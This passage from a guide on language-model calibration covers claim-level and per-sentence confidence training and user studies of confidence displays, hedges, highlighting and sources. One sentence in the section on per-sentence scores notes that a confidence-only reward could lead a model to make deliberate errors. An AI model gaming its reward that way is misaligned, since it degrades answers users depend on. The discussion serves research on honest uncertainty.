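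The claims in an answer are rarely independent. If a biography describes the wrong person, for example, most of its claims are wrong. When an answer makes ten claims that are each 95% likely to be right, the chance that it contains no errors ranges from 50%, if no two errors ever occur together, to 95%, if the claims are always all right or all wrong. The average number of wrong claims is 0.5 in every case.

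The 95% figure is the average for each claim and the 60% figure is the chance that the whole answer is right, but the user can't tell from either which claim to check. Suppose instead that nine of the ten claims are 99% likely to be right and one is 59% likely. The average is still 95%, and the chance that all ten are right is 54%. If the user knows which claim is doubtful, they can check it and correct it if necessary, and the answer is then 91% likely to be free of errors. When all ten claims are at 95%, checking one raises the figure only from 60% to 63%.

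### Splitting an answer into claims

To measure calibration in long answers, a team needs to know how confident the model is in each claim and whether the claim is correct. It can have a language model split the answer into short statements that each make sense alone, so that "He left in 2005" becomes "Rory Byrne left Ferrari in 2005". The model then removes opinions, and a grader checks the remaining claims against reference documents. For confidence, the team can use the number stated with a claim, use a table to convert the claim's uncertainty phrase into a number, or sample more answers to the same question and count how many support the claim.

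Developers need to check how language models convert uncertainty phrases into numbers. Petridis and colleagues describe earlier work in which models assigned the same phrase a higher probability when they believed the statement it accompanied, a bias much larger in models than in people. When a model grades hedged claims, developers should therefore show it the phrase without the claim.

Claims from one answer also provide less evidence than the same number of separate answers, because they tend to be right or wrong together. With m claims per answer and a correlation of ρ between them, n claims are worth about

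n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. If a team grades 100 answers with ten claims each and the correlation is 0.2, its 1,000 verdicts are worth about 360.

Splitting an answer into claims doesn't by itself produce reliable confidence estimates. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* (2026) reports mixed results. On TriviaQA, its method gave Llama 3.1 8B an ECE of 0.20 and an AUROC of 0.55, while Platt scaling reached an ECE of 0.01 with an AUROC of 0.50. Neither was much use for finding errors, though a claim-level method has less to offer on short trivia answers than on longer ones. The paper leaves estimating confidence for interdependent claims to future work.

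### A confidence score after every sentence

Writing a score after every sentence avoids the cost of extracting claims. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LoVeC*, trained two models of 8 and 9 billion parameters to do this on a scale from 0 to 10. For each sentence, a fact-checking model with access to evidence gives a factuality score f between 0 and 1. If c is the stated confidence, the main reward is the log score, averaged over the sentences:

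f ln c + (1 − f) ln(1 − c).

When f is always 0 or 1, this is the ordinary log score. When a sentence can be partly right, the best c is the average f. A score of 5 may therefore mean that the model has even odds of being right about one fact, or that it expects one of two facts to be wrong. Shorter sentences make the scores easier to interpret.

*Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) uses the same kind of reward in two versions, one with a confidence score after each sentence and one with a single score for the whole report. A team that wants a single score has to define what that score predicts. For the ten-claim answer above, the best score would be 95% if it predicts the share of claims that are right, and 60% if it predicts the chance that all ten are right.

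Zhang and colleagues tried training with GRPO, using this reward, and with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from pairs of better and worse replies. Both replies in a pair contained the same sentences, but the better one had the fact-checker's scores and the worse one had random wrong scores. The models trained on descriptions of people, places and things that users had asked chatbots about. The table shows Llama 3 8B's results on a separate set of biographies. Rank correlation measures how well confidence orders sentences by factuality, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly).

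| Method | ECE | Brier score | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the untrained model | 0.24 | 0.21 | 0.01 |
| Agreement among sampled answers (LUQ) | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.64 |
| Fine-tuning on the fact-checker's scores | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.59 |
| GRPO | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.69 |
| DPO | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.67 |

The trained models ranked sentences only slightly better than agreement did, and recalibration could have lowered agreement's ECE. The trained models' main advantage is that they were about 20 times as fast, because they need no extra samples. A team that can run both can combine the two signals, which raised the rank correlation by about 0.05.

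Like any reward for confidence alone, the log score could in principle encourage a model to make deliberate errors. Zhang and colleagues added rewards for informativeness and format, and found that the answers did not get shorter or less accurate. A team that repeats the training should monitor both length and accuracy.

### Training on readers' forecasts

*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines a model's calibration by the predictions readers make from its text. A reader sees a paragraph written by the model, then uses it to assign a probability to each possible answer to a related question. The model is calibrated if readers' probabilities are calibrated, so that answers they give a 70% chance are right 70% of the time. This definition applies to long answers as well as short ones, and it accounts for how readers interpret phrases. If readers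 take "probably" to mean 60%, a calibrated model uses it for claims that are right 60% of the time.

In the first stage of training, a model writes many paragraphs on a topic, and a stronger model merges them into a summary whose confidence statements reflect how often each claim appeared. If 90% of the paragraphs name one band and 5% name another, the summary describes the first as very likely and the second as a remote possibility. In the second stage, fine-tuning on these summaries teaches the first model to write such statements in a single attempt.

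In the second stage, reinforcement learning rewards the model with the logarithm of the probability that a reader gives to the right answer. Human readers would be too slow, so two small models take their place. One lists the answers that the paragraph suggests, and the other gives each a probability. These probabilities might not add up to 100%, so the model being trained could raise its reward by writing text that makes every answer look certain. To prevent this, the reward subtracts λ times the difference between their sum and 1. When the sum is near 1, inflating all the probabilities by 1% adds about 0.01 to the logarithm but subtracts 0.01λ, so inflation lowers the reward if λ is above 1.

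Band and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on trivia topics and compared it with a version trained only to be factual. Readers' forecasts were much better calibrated with the first model than with the second, at equal or better accuracy. This held for human readers on trivia and for simulated readers on science and biomedical questions. Readers were told to ignore what they already knew, so the results apply best to users who depend heavily on the product.

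The model also produced reasonably calibrated claims in biographies, a task it hadn't trained on. Its accuracy there rose partly because it made vaguer claims, which are easier to get right. When writing about Rory Byrne, a South African racing car designer, the model trained for factuality called him British and listed a career with dates, all in a confident tone. The calibrated model gave a 75% chance that he had worked for teams like Ferrari and McLaren and was unsure whether he was born in Ireland or Scotland. It also gave a 90% chance that he had won design awards including the Loeb Award, a prize for business journalism. One biography is too little to judge whether the model's 90% claims are usually right, but the hedge about his birthplace shows that every alternative a model offers can be wrong.

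### Deleting doubtful claims or marking them

Once each claim has a confidence score, the product can delete the doubtful claims or keep and mark them. Deletion also removes many correct claims when confidence separates right from wrong only moderately well. In a simulation by Yona and colleagues, a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71, the same as the invented product's, had to withhold 52% of its correct answers to cut its error rate from 25% to 5%. With an AUROC of 0.85, it still had to withhold about 28%.

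Suppose a long answer has ten claims in the same proportions as the invented product's three groups. The table extends the earlier calculation for hedged answers, with an error penalty of 3, to all three groups. The last column shows how many of the wrong claims readers would have to reject for marking claims to work better than deleting them.

| Share right | Claims | Right | Wrong | Score if stated plainly | Wrong claims readers must reject |
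|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5 | 4 | 1 | +1 | – |
| 60% | 3 | 1.8 | 1.2 | −1.8 | more than 50% |
| 30% | 2 | 0.6 | 1.4 | −3.6 | more than 86% |

Marking could plausibly work for the middle group, although the requirement rises to 67% if the mark also makes readers reject a third of the correct claims. Few marks are likely to work well enough for the bottom group, so the product should delete those claims.

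A mark should cover only the doubtful part of an answer. Yona and colleagues suggest flagging a specific date or line of code, which leaves the rest easy to read. They also recommend giving the reason for the doubt, because readers should respond differently to "it depends on which year you mean" than to "I don't recall the date". Readers will take unmarked text as certain. If a product marks only some claims, the others therefore need to be very reliable, unlike in the example, where one in five unmarked claims is wrong.

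Training a model to leave out doubtful claims can make its answers very short and uninformative. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that this often happened when models were rewarded for avoiding errors. A reward for answers that a judge found more informative than the original model's did not meaningfully increase the number of claims. A reward for the number of claims did, but neither reward resolved the conflict between detail and accuracy.

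Deletion can also make the remaining text misleading. If a tax answer lists three conditions for a refund and the product removes the third without notice because it is doubtful, users will think that two are enough. The product should indicate that there may be another condition, even if it doesn't specify what it is. If later claims depend on a deleted claim, the product has to delete or mark them too.

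## Showing confidence to the user

Developers can show confidence as a percentage or a label, express it through hedges in the text, or shade uncertain words. They can also show several sampled answers, or link to sources and let users judge for themselves. Researchers have tested all of these methods on people, and the displays often changed how people felt about an answer without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

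### How to test a display

A confidence display succeeds if it improves appropriate reliance, which means that users accept right answers and reject or check wrong ones. Raising or lowering users' trust isn't a success in itself, because they may then accept more wrong answers or reject more right ones. To measure reliance, a team gives people answers that it has already graded and records whether they accept, reject or check each one.

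| Measure | How to calculate it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance of right answers | Share of right answers that people adopt | Some people already knew the answer |
| Acceptance of wrong answers | Share of wrong answers that people adopt | It also falls when people reject everything |
| Reliance gap | Acceptance of right answers minus acceptance of wrong ones | It treats both kinds of mistake as equally costly |
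| Final accuracy | Share of people's own final answers that are right | It depends on how many wrong answers the test includes |
| Checking | Share of answers for which people open a source or run a search | People who check can still miss the error |
| Editing | Share of a draft that people change | Correct text needs no changes |

Suppose the invented product answers only the 500 questions in its top group, and gets 400 right and 100 wrong. A user gains 1 point for accepting a right answer, loses 3 for accepting a wrong one, and scores 0 for rejecting any answer.

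| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 90% | +110 |
| One that lowers trust evenly | 75% | 70% | +90 |
| One that improves reliance | 90% | 60% | +180 |

Lowering trust evenly leaves users worse off, even though they accept fewer wrong answers. To get the result in the last row, users need a way to tell right answers from wrong ones within the group. The product gives all 500 answers the same confidence, so confidence can't help here, but a link to a good source might.

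Many experiments make half of the answers wrong to collect enough data on errors. This favors displays that make people more cautious. With 250 right and 250 wrong answers and the same acceptance rates, lowering trust equally in right and wrong answers would appear to gain 100 points instead of losing 20. A team should therefore combine the acceptance rates it measures with its product's real error rate.

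The test also has to be fairly large. If a display reduces the share of wrong answers that people accept from 80% to 70%, a team needs about 290 judgments of wrong answers for each display to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop, and more if each person judges several answers.

### Percentages and labels

A percentage gives the most detail about a model's confidence, but a high or low label is quicker to read. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) compared them in three studies in *When Should I Trust This?*. In March 2025 they interviewed eight American chatbot users aged 16 to 29 and showed them mock-ups of a chatbot answering a question about a drug's side effects. The interviewees agreed that knowing the chatbot's confidence would help, often because they would know how much to check. Most preferred a percentage because it seemed more exact.

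The interviewees disagreed, however, about what a figure such as "85% confident" means. Some took it as the probability that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One assumed that a very confident chatbot had already double-checked, so the user didn't need to. Several people switched between readings during the interview. A label such as "About 85 in 100 answers like this one are right" would state the intended meaning, though Warren and colleagues didn't test that wording.

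In a survey of 1,000 American adults who used a chatbot at least once a month, 79% considered it important to know when the chatbot wasn't confident about a health question, compared with 59% for everyday questions. About 95% said they verified answers some of the time, mostly by searching online, reading the chatbot's sources or looking at what other people had said. One of the least common checks was asking the chatbot how confident it was, so a confidence score that appears only on request would probably reach few users.

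In the experiment, 5,151 American adults each looked at one screenshot of a chatbot's answer. The answer explained how to care for a snake plant, solved a physics problem or gave the dose of a blood-pressure drug, and it was either right or wrong. The wrong drug answer recommended a starting dose five times too high. Each participant saw one of six displays:

- no indicator
- a high or low confidence label below the answer
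- the same label in a more prominent chat bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- source icons
- source icons with a sentence about how far the sources agreed

Participants rated the answer and the chatbot, learned whether the answer was right, and then rated the chatbot again.

The choice of display made little difference. At first, trust was slightly higher with the plain label and the source icons than with the percentage, by about 0.13 and 0.16 standard deviations. No two displays differed reliably in how accurate the answer seemed, and the ratings were often no different from those given without an indicator. Once participants knew whether the answer was right, the display no longer affected their trust.

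The next table covers participants who saw some form of confidence. All ratings use a five-point scale.

| Group | Perceived accuracy | Change in trust after learning the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 3.77 | +0.45 |
| Wrong answers | 3.62 | −1.42 |
| High confidence shown | 3.77 | −0.57 |
| Low confidence shown | 3.62 | −0.41 |

Warren and colleagues attached high- and low-confidence labels to both right and wrong answers. Their experiment therefore measures how much labels influence people, but can't show whether accurate labels help them. Changing the label from low to high raised perceived accuracy by 0.15 points, about as much as changing the answer from wrong to right.

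Trust fell furthest after confident errors, perhaps partly because people who saw high confidence started with more trust to lose. One interviewee said that a wrong answer with high confidence would probably make them stop using AI. Such errors will occur even in a perfectly calibrated product, since a user who reads 20 answers marked 95% has a 64% chance of seeing at least one error. Warren and colleagues suggest that conservative confidence indicators may be preferable. Lowering the percentages would make them miscalibrated, but a team can get much the same effect by reserving the "high confidence" label for answers above a stricter cutoff.

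The experiment is weak evidence about how users behave. Participants saw one static screenshot, couldn't open a source and had no decision to make, which may explain why the effects were small. Four of the six authors also worked at Meta, which has its own chatbot.

### Hedged sentences

Hedges need no new interface element, and they strongly affect whether people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) measured how often people relied on answers that began with different phrases. They did so 4% of the time for "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84% for "I'm pretty confident it's". Small differences between phrases mean little, because the shares are all multiples of 4%, which suggests only about 25 responses per phrase. For example, "I'm quite sure it's" scored higher than "I am sure it's", at 92% against 84%.

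*I'm Not Sure, But…* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) tested how hedges affect people's decisions. Its 404 participants answered eight yes-or-no medical questions and could use any resources they wanted, including web search. All but a control group also saw answers from an AI system, which was right on four questions and wrong on the other four. Two of the groups saw hedges on half of the answers, chosen at random. One group's hedges were in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") and the other's were impersonal ("It's not clear, but it seems like...").

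| Group | Agreed with the AI | Final accuracy | Willingness to use the AI (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI without hedges | 81% | 64% | 3.25 |
| First-person hedges | 75% | 73% | 2.91 |
| Impersonal hedges | 78% | 68% | 3.36 |
| No AI | 58% | 74% | – |

The system was right exactly half the time, so we can use the first two columns to estimate how often people accepted right and wrong answers. Without hedges, they accepted about 95% of right answers and 67% of wrong ones. With first-person hedges, they accepted about 98% of right answers and 52% of wrong ones. These figures are approximate because the published averages are estimates from a statistical model.

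The large improvement in reliance is surprising because the hedges were random and carried no information about which answers were wrong. People who saw first-person hedges were about equally accurate on hedged and unhedged answers (76% and 74%), so the hedges seem to have made them more careful in general. They also searched the web more often after a hedged answer (34% of the time compared with 23%). The gain might be smaller for a product that is usually right, and people who saw the hedges were less willing to use the system.

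The evidence doesn't clearly favor first-person hedges over impersonal ones. Their advantage in accuracy was not statistically significant, and people were significantly less willing to use the system when it hedged in the first person. Even with hedges, people who used the system did no better than those who searched without it.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested hedges that carried information. The 301 participants read a question and a model's explanation of its answer, then estimated the probability that the answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, which they took from its token probabilities. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions, and a version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions.

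People who read the models' ordinary explanations overestimated the models' accuracy, and their confidence was a worse guide to which answers were right than the models' own confidence. The researchers then had the models write explanations in three lengths and with low, medium or high certainty. Longer explanations raised people's confidence even when the extra length didn't make the answers more accurate. When the certainty of the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's estimates became better calibrated and a better guide to which answers were right.

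Some of the overestimation may come from the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues selected them to cover the whole range of model confidence, so the models were right only 50% to 63% of the time. Participants who expected a chatbot's usual accuracy would have guessed too high. But the choice of questions can't explain why people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the wording matched the model's confidence. The effect of length also matters when comparing displays, because users may trust a version more just because it has more text.

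### Highlighted words and diagrams

Highlighting shows which part of an answer is doubtful, so users can check a date or a name without rereading everything. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) tested how detailed uncertainty displays should be. They gave 192 people eight difficult medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of which were wrong. One group saw no uncertainty information. Another saw a bar with a single figure for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram that linked the main claim to the arguments for and against it, each with its own figure. The last group saw the answer with uncertain words shaded red. All participants could open links or search the web.

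| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 52% | 66% |
| Bar for the whole answer | 77% | 55% | 62% |
| Diagram of the reasoning | 82% | 52% | 65% |
| Shaded words | 89% | 57% | 65% |

None of the displays improved accuracy. Shading raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers by about six points, so people trusted the system more but were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Perhaps the large amount of unshaded text reassured them. Some participants found the shading useful for seeing what needed checking, while others called it "visual noise".

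People consulted outside sources less often when they saw the diagram. They opened a link for 32% of questions, compared with 56% without any display, and searched the web for 25%, compared with 34%. They accepted wrong answers about as often, but they seem to have studied the diagram instead of outside evidence. That is risky because the same model produced both the diagram and the answer.

This was a hard test for the displays, because the researchers deliberately left the model's uncertainty figures uncorrected, and such figures are often overconfident. The displays differed in both confidence signal and visual design, so the experiment can't show that the level of detail caused the differences in results. Before building a highlighting feature, a team should check that the highlighted words are wrong more often than the others. The per-claim confidence described in the previous section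 is a better basis for highlighting than token probabilities, which also depend on wording.

Highlighting uncertain text can also make people too cautious. Warren and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Bo, Wan and Anderson in which highlighting reduced reliance on wrong answers but led people to reject more right ones.

### Several answers at once

Showing several sampled answers lets users see disagreement without interpreting a number. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) showed each of 19 people a single answer from GPT-4 and two sets of ten answers to the same question. In one set, colors marked the passages that the ten answers had in common.

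The researchers found no significant differences in trust or workload, though a study of 19 people could detect only large ones. In interviews, participants who had asked who invented the lightbulb said they compared the answers and treated agreement as a sign of reliability. One of them instead took the variety of answers as evidence that the model knew many facts.

Showing the user all ten answers has the same weakness as the agreement signal described earlier. A model that repeats a mistake in all ten will look more reliable to the user. Ten answers also take much longer to read than one, and for a factual question a line such as "7 of 10 attempts gave 1932" conveys most of the same information. Showing alternatives makes more sense when the question is ambiguous and several answers could be right.

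### Sources and explanations

Unlike the other displays, sources give users evidence from outside the model. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested them with 308 people, who answered difficult factual questions with help from a fictional AI system. They varied whether the system's answer was right, whether it came with an explanation, and whether it came with three links. The last column applies the acceptance rates to the invented product's top group, which has 400 right and 100 wrong answers, using an error penalty of 3.

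| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Reliance gap | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67% | 78% | −11 points | +34 |
| With explanation | 78% | 83% | −5 points | +64 |
| With sources | 73% | 68% | +5 points | +89 |
| With both | 80% | 77% | +3 points | +89 |

The first gap is negative because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong, so the wrong answers seemed more plausible. Explanations made people accept both right and wrong answers more often. Sources made people accept right answers more often and wrong answers less often, as a display should.

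However, 189 of the 308 participants never opened a source link, and people opened one in only about a quarter of the cases where links were available. When the AI was wrong, 37% of those who opened a link reached the right answer, compared with 24% of those who didn't. People chose whether to click, so some of that difference may reflect how careful they already were.

The links in this experiment were also better than some that products provide, because they all led to real, relevant pages that tended to be accurate. Some of Warren and colleagues' interviewees had come across links to pages that didn't exist. They preferred designs that quote the relevant passage next to the claim, because then they don't have to look for it. A product can also check automatically that each link opens and that the page contains the quoted passage.

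Contradictions in an explanation can also help users notice a wrong answer. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. In one, the model wrote that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted 70% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83% of those with consistent ones. A team that trains its model to write smoother explanations should therefore make sure that the answers improve as well, or users will have one less sign that an answer is wrong.

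More detailed evidence doesn't always change what people do. Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) built PaperTrail, an interface that splits an AI's answer about scientific papers into separate claims and matches each claim to evidence in the papers. It marks unsupported claims and any claims in the papers that the answer left out. They tested it on 26 researchers and engineers at NASA, who edited two AI-written drafts, one with PaperTrail and one with ordinary source citations.

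| Measure | Ordinary citations | PaperTrail |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI (1–7) | 4.22 | 3.68 |
| Share of the draft kept | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 |

Participants' trust fell with PaperTrail, but they kept about as much of the AI's text as before. The researchers suggest that the extra detail distracted participants from the editing, which they had about 20 minutes to do. A study of 26 people could easily miss a moderate change in behavior, and the measure of reliance is crude because it counts changed words whether or not they corrected an error. Still, a team that had measured only trust would have concluded that PaperTrail made people more cautious in practice.

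### Showing every confidence or flagging only doubtful answers

Showing the model's confidence in every answer lets each user apply their own threshold. Someone settling a bet might act on a 60% answer, while someone filing a tax return would check anything below 95%. But users have to interpret a number each time, and they can easily start ignoring a display that appears on every answer. Flagging only the doubtful answers gives users less to interpret and directs their effort to the answers most likely to be wrong. However, users may assume that unflagged answers have been verified.

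How well flags work depends on discrimination, which is how well the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. If the invented product answered all 1,000 questions, it could flag the group with the lowest confidence or the two lowest groups.

| Answers flagged | Wrong answers flagged | Right answers flagged | Error rate among unflagged answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest group (200) | 39% | 9% | 28% |
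| Two lowest groups (500) | 72% | 38% | 20% |

Even the wider flag leaves 100 wrong answers unmarked. Yona and colleagues reviewed published results on realistic factual questions and found that confidence signals mostly have an AUROC between 0.70 and 0.85. The invented product's AUROC of 0.71 is near the bottom of that range, so many real products could flag errors more precisely.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) shows how much precision in an AI's messages matters. In the study, 210 participants watched recordings of an AI choosing puzzle pieces based on a person's descriptions, and judged its moves. With the AI's usual messages, participants accepted 78% of wrong moves and couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones. When the researchers had the AI describe each piece precisely and added a hedge to wrong moves only, participants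 accepted 36% of wrong moves and still accepted 74% of right ones.

The researchers used the correct solutions to decide where to put the hedges, so no real product could place them as well. When they used the AI's own uncertainty estimates instead, which had an AUROC of only about 0.55, participants deferred to the hedges without making better decisions, and the hedges could do more harm than good. Most products that answer factual questions have uncertainty estimates somewhere between these two extremes. The task was also a visual puzzle, and participants only said what they would do.

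A flag also helps only if users can check whether the answer is right. All answers in a flagged group carry the same warning, so a user who accepts fewer of them without checking rejects right and wrong ones alike. Poelitz and colleagues cite a similar 2020 result by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy. Showing confidence scores made people more likely to accept high-confidence recommendations but didn't improve their decisions, because they also struggled with the cases where the AI's confidence was low.

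By the earlier calculation, flagged answers from the invented product's middle group are worth showing only if users reject more than half of the wrong ones. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, people who opened a source still accepted 63% of wrong answers. The questions were unusually hard and participants had little at stake, but the result suggests that a flag and a few links may not be enough when errors are costly; in such cases, declining to answer is safer.

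For most factual products, the better default seems to be to flag doubtful answers and show the reason for the doubt and a relevant source passage beside each flag. Showing a confidence level for every answer suits people who use the product daily, have their own thresholds and can learn what the numbers mean, such as analysts who check claims for a living. In both cases, the product should show the observed error rate of unflagged or high-confidence answers, so that users don't mistake those answers for verified facts.

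### What chatbots show in late 2026

The main chatbots mostly show users sources and general warnings. Warren and colleagues describe citations and links as a common design in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, but presented confidence percentages to their interviewees as speculative designs. Villavicencio and colleagues note that all the major platforms warn users that their systems can make mistakes and that answers need checking.

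A general warning, like Ana's daily forecast of a 30% chance of rain, may be true on average, but it doesn't help users decide which answers to doubt. It may still make people more careful overall, as the random hedges in *I'm Not Sure, But…* did.

Microsoft's *Linguistic uncertainty expressions*, a page of design guidance for AI product teams, recommends first-person hedges such as "I am 60% confident that..." to reduce overreliance. It warns that such measures can backfire and advises teams to test them with their own users. The percentage in such a hedge should come from a recalibrated signal.

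In records of real conversations, chatbots invoke evidence far more often than they link to it. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analyzed conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok and Perplexity from 2023 to 2025. Among about 369,000 answers that made a checkable claim or recommendation and received a relevant reply, 31.9% invoked research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.33% contained a web address. A hand check suggested that about a third of the matches for authority wording were mistaken, which would lower the 31.9% to about 21%. The records also may not preserve every link that users saw. In Perplexity's records, for instance, 40% of the answers with citation-like wording had no source attached.

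The same records show how people react to hedges outside the laboratory. After an answer with uncertain wording, users were about 10% more likely to ask for evidence or confirmation, and 4% more likely to dispute the answer, rather than simply move on. These are correlations, and the records don't show whether users checked elsewhere. The differences are small, so a team shouldn't assume that a hedge alone will lead people to check.

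Teams can measure whether users respond to low-confidence flags in their own products by logging how often users open a source after flagged and unflagged answers. If the two rates are the same, users are probably ignoring the flags. If users check flagged answers more often, the team still needs a test with graded answers to find out whether users catch the errors.
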